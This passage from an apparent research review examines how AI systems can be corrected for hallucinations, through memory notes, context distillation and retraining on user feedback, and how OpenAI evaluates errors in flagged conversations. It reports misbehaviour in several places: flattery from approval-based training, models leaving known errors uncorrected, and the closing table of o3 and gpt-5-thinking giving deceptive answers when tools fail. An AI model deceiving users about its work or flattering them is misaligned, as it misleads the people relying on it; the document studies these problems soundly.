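Verdicts raised the success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. Of the 84 tasks that the agent never solved without memory, it solved 22 with corrections and five with verdicts alone. A few of these successes may be luck, because Tablan and colleagues gave the baseline only four attempts at each task, and it might have solved some of the 84 in another four. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, also improved with corrections, from 24.8% to 39.7%.

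These results measure task success, not hallucination rates. An agent can tell a customer something false and still leave the database correct, or fail by choosing the wrong action without saying anything false. The feedback was also always accurate, whereas feedback from users is not always accurate.

The results give little evidence about errors that nobody has flagged. By the end of the first round, the store held lessons from nearly all the other tasks, yet success in that round was about the same as without memory. The agent improved when it repeated a task with the conversation worded differently. Tablan and colleagues suggest that the tasks are too independent for lessons to carry over, but this also means that the experiment gives no evidence that lessons help with other tasks.

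A stored rule also did not always work. After solving a task with corrections, Mistral solved it again on the next attempt only 65% of the time. With verdicts alone, it did so 88% of the time, though for a smaller set of tasks.

### Turning users' corrections into notes

In *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback*, Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues (2025) describe FLARE, a system they built at Intel. It is closer to the *Ostrander* case because it starts from users' own comments. Suppose a user writes "Wrong, it is Donald Trump" after the assistant names Joe Biden as the current US president. A model uses the conversation to turn this comment into a complete, dated statement, and writes a clean version of the question that the statement answers. Another model merges duplicate or conflicting comments. When someone later asks a similar question, FLARE puts the stored statement in the prompt with the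 usual retrieved documents.

On 30 questions about events in 2024 and 2025, FLARE raised the average score from 3.06 to 3.91 out of 5, as graded by a language model. Pelc and colleagues derived those questions from material that users had already commented on, so the result mostly shows that a correction works for related questions. FLARE also doesn't check users' corrections against an independent source. If a user wrongly insisted that a real precedent was invented, the system could pass that error on to everyone who asked a similar question.

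*MemoryBench* (2025) tested how systems learn from simulated user feedback on several kinds of task and found that specialized memory systems did not consistently beat ordinary retrieval over the same records.

### How in-context corrections fail

Unless the system saves it, a correction made in conversation is lost when the conversation ends. A correction made in one lawyer's conversation about luggage, for example, would not carry over to another lawyer's conversation or to a new one with the same lawyer.

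Long conversations can lose corrections too. When the text approaches the limit of what a model can read, many systems replace the older part with a summary, a process called compaction. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, put 2,000 invented drug measurements into the prompt of Claude Sonnet 4.5, then had the model compress them to about a thirty-seventh of their length. The model then failed to answer 60% of questions about individual facts, though with only 20 questions, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Before compaction, the same model had answered nearly every question correctly with up to 7,000 facts in its prompt.

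In all 12 failed cases, the model said that it lacked the information rather than inventing a measurement. Losing a new fact in this way therefore need not cause a hallucination. Losing a correction is more dangerous, because the model may return to the false belief in its weights. Zahn and Chana found a similar problem with 20 unusual project decisions, such as a client's ban on a popular database. After three rounds of compaction, an average of 46% of the decisions survived, and the model confidently continued to work in ways that violated the lost ones.

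Retrieval can miss a correction that is in the store. In Zahn and Chana's tests, retrieval by embedding led to the right answer every time on ordinary collections of up to 10,000 facts. But when groups of documents differed only in a number or a date, it ranked the right one first only 20% of the time. Court decisions with similar names, parties and subjects could cause the same confusion. Looking facts up by an exact key, such as a drug and its target, solved the problem, but it would not help the lawyer who asks about luggage without naming *Ostrander*.

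A model may not follow the right text even when it is in the prompt. In Saka's chat-format test, one answer in five was still wrong. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), models received targeted feedback from a second model that had the correct solution, but still failed to correct some of their answers.

Models also accept false corrections. The model that Prasad and colleagues trained withdrew true claims about a real Supreme Court case after a probe wrongly flagged them. In a single conversation, such a mistake misleads one user, but a shared memory store can spread it to many, and training on it can spread it to everyone who uses the model. Developers therefore need to check a correction more carefully before storing it in shared memory, and more carefully still before training on it.

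### Cost, removal and lifetime

Training has a large one-time cost, whereas a note adds a cost to every conversation that includes it. Zahn and Chana put the cost of a question with 7,000 facts in the prompt at $0.57, which implies about $3 per million tokens. At that price, adding one 27-token note to every conversation would cost about $80 per million conversations, and adding all 7,000 would cost about $570,000. Looking up only the relevant fact costs $0.002 per question. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing* found the same trade-off in time. Weight edits took longer to make but did not slow down later answers, while retrieval allowed quick corrections but made answers slower. After each change to the weights, a developer also has to retest the whole model for safety and lost abilities.

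A mistaken correction is easier to undo in the context than in the weights. A developer can delete a note from the context, but restoring an old copy of the weights also discards any training done since the edit. Researchers are working on more selective ways to reverse edits, and *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) identifies a small set of weights that maintains edits to many different facts. A correction stored in a separate adapter is easier to remove, as long as nobody has merged the adapter into the model.

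Notes can also remain useful after a developer switches to a different model. Tablan and colleagues had two models, Mistral and Sonnet, each build a memory from corrections, then froze each memory and gave it to the other model. Mistral's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% with Sonnet's notes, a larger gain than it got from its own. Sonnet's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's. A weight edit can't be transferred to a different model in a comparable way, but a developer who has kept the training examples can train the new model on them.

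### Context distillation

Developers can also try to train a model's weights so that it behaves without a note as it would with one. In context distillation, a teacher, which is a copy of the model, reads the note, and a student without the note is trained to match the teacher word by word on practice answers. O'Neill and colleagues also used this method, and Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues trained their models with it.

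The developer has to choose whether the student model writes the practice answers itself. Earlier experiments found that a model forgets less when it trains on its own text, which seems to favor the student. But three papers from October and November 2026 found that the usual form of this method teaches new facts poorly.

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) used random tables of digits as facts and multi-step calculations with those tables as a skill. The teacher models had learned the extra facts or the skill through training, not from a document. Students taught the skill solved 79% of problems with an unfamiliar structure, up from under 1%. Students taught new facts answered only 13% of simple questions about them correctly.

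Part of the reason is how training measures the difference between student and teacher. The usual choice is the reverse divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher), which weights each word by the student's probability for it. A new fact consists of words to which the student assigns very low probabilities, so those words get little weight. Suppose there are only two possible next words, and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 99% while the student gives it 0.1%. Under the reverse divergence, the formula in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (Cho, Jeon and Choo, 2026) yields a push of 0.011 toward the right word. The forward divergence, KL(teacher ‖ student), yields a push of 0.989, about 86 times as strong. When Tang and Yang switched to the forward divergence, students learned far more of the facts.

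The other problem is that the student has to get the start of an answer right before it can train on the rest. In an example from Cho and colleagues, the correct code is ABCD, but the student first writes X. It then learns from the teacher's continuation after X, which does not help it learn what follows A. In their tests with random codes, students trained on their own answers could learn short codes with the forward divergence, but usually failed on codes longer than a few dozen tokens. Students trained on the teacher's answers learned codes of every length tested.

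Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, sorted mathematics problems by how often a model solved them in 128 attempts. Training the model on its own answers worked better when it solved the problem in more than 60% of attempts. On problems it never solved, training on its own answers taught it very little, while training on the teacher's answers helped substantially. This difference matters for detected errors because they are questions the model gets wrong.

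These results fit the earlier evidence on forgetting. Keeping a model close to its existing behavior protects old knowledge but also slows the learning of anything the model would not say by itself. O'Neill and colleagues found better retention with the student's own text, but their facts were short, and they measured how much the student retained after learning later facts.

Later methods let the teacher step in only where the student needs it. Hao and colleagues find the passage where an answer goes wrong and have the teacher rewrite just that part, which beat the strongest alternatives on mathematics, programming and agent tasks. Cho and colleagues adjust the amount of help at each word. Where the teacher and student disagree strongly, the teacher is more likely to choose the next word and training uses more of the forward divergence. They trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on each of 20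 research papers and scored how far its answers overlapped with the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training | Score without the paper in the prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| Distillation on the student's own answers | 0.39 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 0.49 |
| Cho and colleagues' method | 0.56 |

The untrained model scored 0.76 with the paper in its prompt, so the best method achieved about two-thirds of the possible gain. The score does not separate false answers from admissions of ignorance, and the model learned only one paper at a time.

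*RoDeL* (Yan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the teacher to teach. The teacher answers practice questions about a document, and the system distills those answers into a small adapter. A student then uses the adapter to answer other questions, and reinforcement learning rewards both according to how well the student does. With 270 training documents, training both at the same time raised average scores over ordinary distillation by about 21 points on familiar kinds of question and 18 on unfamiliar ones. However, each document has its own adapter, so a system with many documents still has to choose the right adapter for each question, just as it would have to choose the right notes. Combining adapters can lower accuracy, which fell from 57% to 23.5% on technical support questions when Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues averaged the adapters for three retrieved documents instead of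 using one.

Distillation comes closest to matching a correction in the context when the correction is a rule of behavior. Saka trained an eight-billion-parameter model on the text of a hidden rule for classifying sets of three numbers. The model could recite the rule perfectly but classified new sets no better than chance. Saka then distilled the judgments the model made with the rule in its prompt. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.83 without the rule, compared with 0.84 with the rule in its prompt. In a similar run, its arithmetic hardly changed. Similarly, a developer might distill the habit of searching before citing a case and keep the list of invented cases in a database.

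Such a model would still need to follow the text it finds. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) tests whether distillation on a student model's own answers affects this, by changing the crucial evidence in a document and checking whether the model's answer changes too. A developer who combines corrections in the weights with corrections in the context needs to run the same check, because an assistant that answers from its weights despite a newer note in its context is harder to correct.

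## Simulated deployments that train on user feedback

Someone or something has to detect an error before a developer can store a correction in the weights or the context. Most conversations with a released assistant have no answer key, so a user's reaction is often the only sign that an answer was wrong. If the developer repeatedly retrains on those reactions, each version of the model writes the answers that the next version learns from, and mistakes in the feedback can accumulate.

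### What users' comments add

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether a user's comment helps a model repair an answer. They started from a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions, many about programming and mathematics. Gemini 3 Flash made four faulty versions of each answer by swapping cause and effect, leaving out a crucial detail, replacing a name with a related one, or reversing a condition. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts from a database became one to delete every account. Two models revised the 2,000 faulty answers, once without a comment and once with a simulated user's comment that explained the fix.

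| Share of errors repaired | Without the comment | With the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The gain on planted errors is partly unsurprising, because the comment contained the solution. But a comment that only said something was wrong also helped. It raised Gemini's repair rate from 86.3% to 89.7% and Qwen's from 49.2% to 59.5%. (The paper gives both 42.7% and 49.2% as Qwen's rate without a comment.)

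For the real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues first had a model remove comments that expressed a personal wish, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. The model classified only 47.9% of the comments as applying to everyone who might ask the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of its decisions. A developer who trained shared weights on every comment would therefore impose many individual preferences on all users.

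The repair rates for real conversations are less reliable than those for planted errors. A grading model decided whether each revision had addressed the comment. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.24 for real conversations and 0.81 for planted errors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A revision that obeyed a mistaken user would also count as a repair.

### Is the feedback too noisy to train on?

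Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They collected real conversations in which users seemed dissatisfied and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either from the original question alone or with the user's complaint as a guide. They then fine-tuned two seven-billion-weight models on 20,000 answers of one kind or the other. On MT-Bench, a set of short questions, using the complaints gave better results in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex questions, it gave worse results in all four. The largest gap was for a Mistral model, which scored 52 without the complaints and 32 with them.

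Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the grading is at fault. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared Gemini 3 Flash's two revisions for each planted error, it preferred the one written without the comment in 38% of cases and the one written with it in 27%, although the comments had led to more repairs. The researchers also looked at only the cases in which the revision with the comment fixed the error and the other did not. The grader chose the correct revision in 55% of those cases for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions and 81% for Qwen's. On real conversations, the figures were 34% and 54%. Revisions written without a comment changed style more often and substance less often, and the grader seems to have favored stylistic changes.

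Graders also did worse on errors they could not repair themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash graded Qwen's revisions, it picked the correct one 88% of the time for errors it could repair without help, and 72% of the time for errors it needed the comment to repair. A developer who uses a model of similar ability to evaluate feedback training may therefore discard a method that works.

This weakens Liu and colleagues' result, because GPT-4 scored their trained models. It does not settle the matter, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised answers and did not train a model. Part of the disagreement may come from whether the grader is shown the user's complaint. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, a scoring model rated the answer based on the complaint higher 19% of the time when it was given only the original question, and 48% of the time when it was also given the complaint.

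Collecting user feedback is difficult too. In conversations that Liu and colleagues had labeled by hand, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback and was right about 61% of what it marked as feedback. Praise was a poor guide to quality. In one of their two datasets, users often praised a model for complying with a request it should have refused. Training on approval can also encourage flattery. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users.

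### Training on the user's next message

A developer can skip the step of writing a better answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use a form of context distillation in which the text the teacher reads is the user's reply. For each word of the original answer, they calculate

credit = log( probability of the word given the user's reply ÷ probability without it )

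and training makes words with positive credit more likely and words with negative credit less likely. Suppose the assistant gave the name *Ostrander* a probability of 60%, and the lawyer replies that no such case exists. If the model would give the name only 3% after reading that reply, the credit is log(0.03/0.60) = −3.0, so training pushes the name down. If the lawyer instead asks for a sum, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing.

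Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations that contained feedback. Its score on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 62.5 to 63.3. When they trained it on unfiltered conversations, the AlpacaEval gain shrank to 1.4 points and the MMLU-Pro gain disappeared. They did not measure hallucination, and they note that the method cannot distinguish honest feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

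They also found that a change of topic sometimes produced slightly positive credit, particularly on words the model had been unsure about. If that happens here, a lawyer who believes the *Ostrander* citation and moves on to another question could slightly reinforce it.

### A model that retrains every night

These experiments each used at most a few rounds of training. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran a much longer loop, with 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year. In most of them, the agent was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, working as a shopping assistant in WebShop, a simulated online store. Each day had the same steps:

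1. The agent attempts 30 shopping requests, and a simulated user reacts to each result in words.
2. A judge decides which attempts were good enough to learn from. If it rejects one, the agent usually gets a second try, and a successful retry becomes a lesson.
3. At night, supervised fine-tuning on the accepted attempts updates a small adapter, while the original weights stay fixed. The training includes recent lessons from earlier days, and also applies DPO to pairs made from a failed attempt and its successful retry.
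4. The next morning, the agent takes an exam of 50 requests that it never trains on, scored from 0 to 100.

Kongsilp varied the judge. The table gives average exam scores after 14 days in tests where a simulated user reacted plainly to the outcome. Agents started at about 13, and those that never trained ended at 14.

| Judge | What it goes by | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The store's own score for the purchase | 63 |
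| Stated verdict | The type of reaction the simulated user gave, read without error | 42 |
| Self | The agent's own review of what it did | 27 |
| Self with user | The same review, plus the user's words | 23 |
| Separate reader | A second, frozen model that sees the request and the user's reaction | 40 |

Agents that judged their own work did well at first. After a week they averaged 55, or 45 if they also read the user's words, compared with 62 for agents trained on the true outcome. Every self-judging agent's score then fell in the second week. In five year-long runs, self-judging agents that also read the user's words peaked at 52 around day 6, were back at their starting level by day 14 and averaged 5 at the end of the year. A single agent trained on the true outcome stayed between 55 and 64. Lowering the learning rate over time or freezing older adapters and adding new ones did not prevent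 the decline.

One likely cause is that between 17% and 47% of the attempts the self-judging agents learned from had failed. The comparison is imperfect, because agents trained on the true outcome got no retries and no preference pairs.

The scores also measure a narrow skill. Before training, the agent bought something in only 19% of exam tasks and ran out of steps in the rest. After two weeks of training on the true outcome, it bought something in 99%, but the products matched the requests no better than before. Kongsilp uses "collapsed" to describe an agent that had nearly stopped buying anything.

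### Politeness read as success

Kongsilp next made the simulated users more realistic, so that some thanked the agent for trying and gave up. In one case, the agent bought nothing for a shopper who wanted loafers. The shopper thanked it warmly and left, and the separate reader gave the attempt its top score with 92% confidence. Three of five agents trained on one to three such failures on their first night. Their exam scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered.

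A new version of the reader first checked whether a reaction gave a clear verdict on the result, and scored only the reactions that did. On recorded reactions, this reduced the share of give-ups and polite complaints that were misread as success from 15.8% to 1.0%. The test makes the new version look somewhat better than it is, because the guide used to label its training data included an example almost identical to the loafer shopper's reply.

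With this reader, four of five agents scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 scored by agents trained on the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite give-up. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had received about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for agents trained on the true outcome. Kongsilp does not know whether having so few lessons caused the decline, since agents with even fewer had kept their gains for two weeks in an earlier test.

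Across 97 of the two-week runs, agents with a higher share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to end with lower scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a higher share always went with a lower score. Excluding the agents trained on the true outcome weakened the correlation to −0.61. The correlation is also partly circular, because an agent that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from.

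The first night gives better evidence because all agents began it at about the same level. Seven of the 20 agents trained with some version of the separate reader learned from a failed attempt that night. Six of those seven collapsed, while none of the other 13 did.

### Decay despite correct lessons

A perfect judge may not be enough if the training method is poor. In *Success Can Still Fail*, Ng and Dodgson (2026) repeatedly trained a seven-billion-parameter model to delete unneeded files, using only attempts that a program had verified as successful. Each round trained a new adapter on up to three recent batches of successes and a fixed set of older examples. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, all three runs stopped between rounds six and eight because the agents no longer produced enough successes to train on.

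Agents trained with anchored supervised fine-tuning completed all ten rounds and reached 92% success. The method gives less weight to words the model considers unlikely and penalizes departures from the original model's predictions. Neither change was enough alone. With only the weighting, agents succeeded 22% of the time in round six. The data was still useful, because success rose to 67% when Ng and Dodgson trained new adapters on it with both changes.

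Kongsilp's agents might therefore have lasted longer with another training method, although ordinary fine-tuning on the true outcome held up for a year in WebShop. The weighting probably weakens factual corrections, because the right name is often a word to which the model assigns a low probability. If that probability is 10%, the weighting reduces the push toward the word from 0.90 to 0.09.

Repeated training on a model's own text has caused decay in other settings too:

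- *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026), which trains models to absorb new passages, reports that accuracy in one setup fell from 35.1% to 6.7% in a single extra round. In another, accuracy held steady while the number of distinct outputs per 100 fell from 82 to 5, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the change.
- *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) found that a model retrained on its own rewrites of a text gradually made them shorter and safer, and then answered fewer questions correctly. It suggests keeping the original passage in the training data.
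- According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), performance on rare entities is among the first things to deteriorate.

### Errors the user cannot see

In WebShop, the simulated user always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp also tested airline and shop customer service agents on τ²-bench, a benchmark where success depends on a database the customer never sees. Customers often sincerely thanked the agent after it charged the wrong payment method or missed a detail. The separate reader interpreted the thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons were failures.

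Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks completed by the larger agents, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from 23% to 4%. For agents trained on the true outcome, it also fell, to 13%, apparently because about three-quarters of their lessons came from airline tasks and their other skills suffered. With only three agents in each group, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The gap was much clearer on airline tasks, which both groups had practiced. Agents trained on the true outcome completed 35% of those tasks, and the other group completed 2%.

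A false statement that the user believes would probably have the same effect. This is an inference, because Kongsilp measured failed tasks, not false statements. A lawyer who trusts the *Ostrander* citation has no reason to complain and may well thank the assistant. Even a system that read user reactions perfectly would therefore accept the answer as a good example.

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 contain a false statement. Users notice 30 of the false answers and complain. They believe the other 70 and thank the assistant for a fifth of them, the same fraction as for the 900 accurate answers. Training on the thanked answers then uses 180 accurate answers and 14 false ones. Because users believed all 14, training on them could make convincing false answers more common, even though the feedback appears to have improved the data by lowering the error rate from 10% to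 about 7%.

The rest of the conversation may not expose the error either. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) found that eight models failed to correct a factual error during a routine task 19% to 90% of the time, and that the models whose internal activity it examined showed signs of recognizing the error. If the lawyer next asks for a letter based on *Ostrander*, the assistant may write it without mentioning the error.

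Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do later, such as returning a product or canceling a booking. For the lawyer, the equivalent might be a court's objection weeks afterwards. The developer would have to trace that objection back to the original answer, and many false statements never have such a visible consequence.

### Sorting feedback before training

Some methods decide how each comment should affect the model before training on it. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan et al., 2026) splits comments into parts and sorts them into three groups. It trains one adapter on corrections that any good answer to the question would need, and this adapter changes the model's default answers. It trains a second adapter on optional refinements, such as adding an analogy, and this adapter reads a draft and decides whether to suggest a change. It does not train on unrelated, contradictory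 or unclear parts.

In real conversations, Qwen3-8B classified only 19% of the parts as necessary corrections, 43% as refinements and 38% as nothing to learn from. Training a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model on the sorted comments raised its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, by about four points and left its MMLU-Pro score unchanged. Sending corrections and refinements through the same adapter reduced the IFEval gain by about two points.

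Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, instead ask how surprising the feedback is. Their system, UNO, turns each complaint into rules for a better answer and has the model rewrite its answer to follow them. It also has the model guess the rules without seeing the complaint, and measures how far the guesses are from the real ones. UNO then treats groups of similar questions differently:

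- Where the guesses are close, it trains an adapter on the rewritten answers and keeps the adapter only if it does well enough against the original model on other questions from the group.
- Where they are far off, or the adapter fails that test, it trains a critic that predicts what users would object to. The unchanged model then revises its draft in response to the critic.

On one set of tasks with simulated feedback, UNO raised the score of phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, from 46.5 to 52.6. Ordinary DPO on the same rewritten answers lowered the score to 32.6, which suggests that careless training on user logs can be worse than not training at all.

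Wang and colleagues point out that surprising feedback may contain something valuable that the model does not know, or may be wrong, and that a self-improving system cannot tell which. The correction of *Ostrander* would probably look surprising, because the assistant had just presented the case as real. UNO would then train a critic to flag such citations without changing the assistant's weights.

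Both methods rely on the model to interpret the comments, and neither checks the users' claims against a source. A developer could add the kind of fact-checking program that researchers use to build preference pairs. That program would also have to check answers that drew no complaint, since sorting comments cannot reveal unreported errors.

### Small agents and large assistants

Kongsilp's agents had 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters and trained on very few lessons. Those that used the separate reader had at most six lessons on the first night, so one failure could dominate the update. If a company trained a large model on thousands of comments at once, a single mistake would have less effect, and the company could test the new weights before releasing them. A larger model may also judge its own work better.

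But a larger judge does not solve every problem. The 32-billion-parameter model that labeled training data for Kongsilp's reader mistook about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic comments for approval. Even a larger judge cannot tell from a user's reaction whether a statement is true if the user does not know.

Experiments with simulated users probably overstate how informative real feedback is. Li and colleagues compared the simulated comments in one benchmark with comments from real conversations. They counted a comment as fully usable if it was relevant and specific, identified a problem, and gave enough detail to act on. They found fully usable feedback for 97% of the simulated tasks and 50% of the real ones, and the gap was almost as large when they compared similar types of task.

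None of these training experiments measured how often the model stated falsehoods before and after. An agent can stop buying products without saying anything false, and an assistant can become more popular while inventing more citations. A direct test would be to train a large model for several rounds on factual questions, with an answer key hidden from the users, and vary the share of false answers that the users believe. Errors that users noticed, errors they believed, and refusals would be counted separately. If the inference from τ²-bench is right, the errors users notice would become rarer with each round, but the errors they believe would not.

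## What deployed systems show

Companies that run large assistants are well placed to run such a test, because they collect error reports from real users and release a new model every few months. OpenAI reports that its newer models make fewer errors in conversations that users had flagged, but it does not say in its descriptions of the test how much of the gain, if any, comes from training on flagged errors.

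### OpenAI's test on flagged conversations

OpenAI tests new models on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error. It removes identifying details and measures how often the new model makes errors in the same conversations. In the version OpenAI described in August 2026, a grading model with web access looks for false claims, and OpenAI reports claim-level and response-level error rates.

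OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) added a measure of whether the new model repeats the specific error that the user flagged. If the model answered the luggage question by inventing a different case, the answer would count as an error but not as a repeat of *Ostrander*.

The table combines these results with those from three OpenAI publications: *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), a launch announcement; *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August versions; and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

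| New model | Compared with | Result on flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | GPT-5.4 | Claims 23% more likely to be correct; 3% fewer answers with an error |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer errors; significantly fewer repeats of the flagged error |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates about 60% lower |
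| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates about 30% lower |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors; significantly fewer repeats |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna (September) | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | Substantially fewer errors; fewer repeats |

Every new model did at least slightly better than the one it was compared with, but these reductions can't meaningfully be multiplied together because the rows use different measures and different earlier models.

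The July result is most relevant to whether correcting flagged errors also reduces errors that nobody flagged. OpenAI's wording suggests that the share of answers repeating the flagged error fell by more percentage points than the share containing any error. If so, some answers avoided the flagged error but contained another.

### Answer length and the choice of conversations

A model can improve on this test without becoming more accurate. GPT-5.5 wrote more claims per answer than GPT-5.4, so the share of answers with an error fell much less than the share of false claims. If 10% of GPT-5.4's claims were false and GPT-5.5 reduced that share by 23%, an increase from ten claims per answer to about 12.5 would have been enough to explain the difference. OpenAI's wording could also mean that the share of correct claims rose by 23%. In that case, at least 19% of GPT-5.4's claims in these conversations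 were false, since the new share of correct claims cannot exceed 100%.

The 37.3% reduction reported for GPT-5.5 Instant is in the number of inaccurate claims, which shorter answers can lower without making the claims more accurate. OpenAI also describes the model's answers as more concise. If they contained 20% fewer claims, the share of claims that were false would have fallen by only about 22%.

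GPT-6 Sol's answers to HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, were about 45% shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If its answers to flagged conversations were also 45% shorter, with 11 claims instead of 20, and 5% of each model's claims were false, the share of answers with an error would fall from 64% to 43%. Length probably explains much less of GPT-6 Astra's gain, because its HealthBench answers were almost exactly as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

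Length also cannot explain most of the 60% reduction in August. GPT-5.6 Sol's HealthBench answers were about a fifth shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's, and if the claims are equally reliable, that can lower the response-level rate by at most about a fifth.

The choice of conversations may also favor the new model. Suppose two models are equally accurate, and each gets wrong half of the questions that the other gets wrong. On questions that users flagged after the old model got them wrong, the old model is wrong every time and the new one half the time. The new model seems to have halved the error rate, but the result would be reversed on questions flagged by its own users. OpenAI's flagged conversations come from users of "prior models", so the size of this effect depends on how many of them involved the old model used in the comparison.

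The August results partly test whether the models learned only to avoid particular flagged errors, because OpenAI also used two other sets of prompts. One represents fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, and the other contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were about 60% lower on all three sets. GPT-5.6 Luna's were about 30% lower on the flagged and fact-heavy sets and more than 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions. If the models had learned only to avoid flagged errors, their gains should have been larger on the flagged set. The improvement therefore seems to be general, although OpenAI chose all three sets because they were likely to produce hallucinations.

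A general improvement can have many causes, including better pre-training, more reasoning and better use of search. OpenAI reports that larger models tend to make fewer factual errors, but size cannot explain Luna's gain, because Luna is smaller than GPT-5.5 Instant.

### The published figures for GPT-6

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's results on flagged conversations as particularly strong at very low reasoning settings, where the model answers quickly, but it gives the exact rates only in a chart. OpenAI repeated the test for its October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), and later that month for GPT-6.1 Terra.

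A figure that received more attention comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which lists a rate of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This benchmark probably measures false statements about the model's own abilities, such as claiming to have a tool that it lacks, because the announcement describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" and reports that Astra was three times less likely to misrepresent what it can do, which matches the ratio of the two figures. If so, the 4.2% does not show how often Astra invents court cases or gets dates wrong.

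The figure also changed after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and then back to 4.2%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version and test setup. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, pointed out that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. With 500 items, a rate of 4.2% would have a margin of error of about 1.8 points from sampling alone. Astra's rate would still be clearly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but a difference between 4.2% and 3% could be due to chance.

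### Did training on flagged errors produce the gain?

OpenAI explains how the flagged-conversation test measures errors but not which training reduced them. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* attributes the smaller models' factuality only to training methods similar to Astra's. OpenAI may train on flagged conversations, on other errors of the same kind, or on neither.

Training on the test conversations would spoil the test. If the *Ostrander* conversation were in both the training data and the test, the new model could learn to avoid that name and pass, then invent *Harcastle v. Northern Packet* for the next lawyer. Even a small overlap would matter. If 3% of the test conversations had been in the training data and training fixed exactly those, the share of answers with an error would fall by about 3%, the same drop as for GPT-5.5.

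OpenAI lists information that users provide among GPT-5.5's training data, and the test descriptions do not specify whether it excludes the flagged conversations from that data. OpenAI is more explicit about some other tests. In the GPT-6 Astra card, it states that after Astra's training had ended, it built two tests of whether the model respects restrictions. For a test of resistance to misuse, it generated half of the prompts with an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data. A similar statement about the flagged conversations would make the results of the tests that use them much easier to interpret.

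A developer could learn more by splitting flagged conversations into two sets and training on only one. Errors on the training set would show whether the corrections worked, and errors on the other set would show whether they also reduced other errors. All conversations flagged for the same false claim would have to go in the same set. The developer would also need to train a second copy of the model without the flagged conversations, because a new release also differs from the previous one in other ways.

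OpenAI has disclosed more about a related kind of training, in which it rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it could not do a task. The table compares gpt-5-thinking with its predecessor, OpenAI o3.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers when a browsing tool is broken | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive answers when an image is missing | 87% | 9% |
| Deceptive answers in coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
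| Questions on AbstentionBench that call for abstaining, where the model abstained | 44% | 53% |

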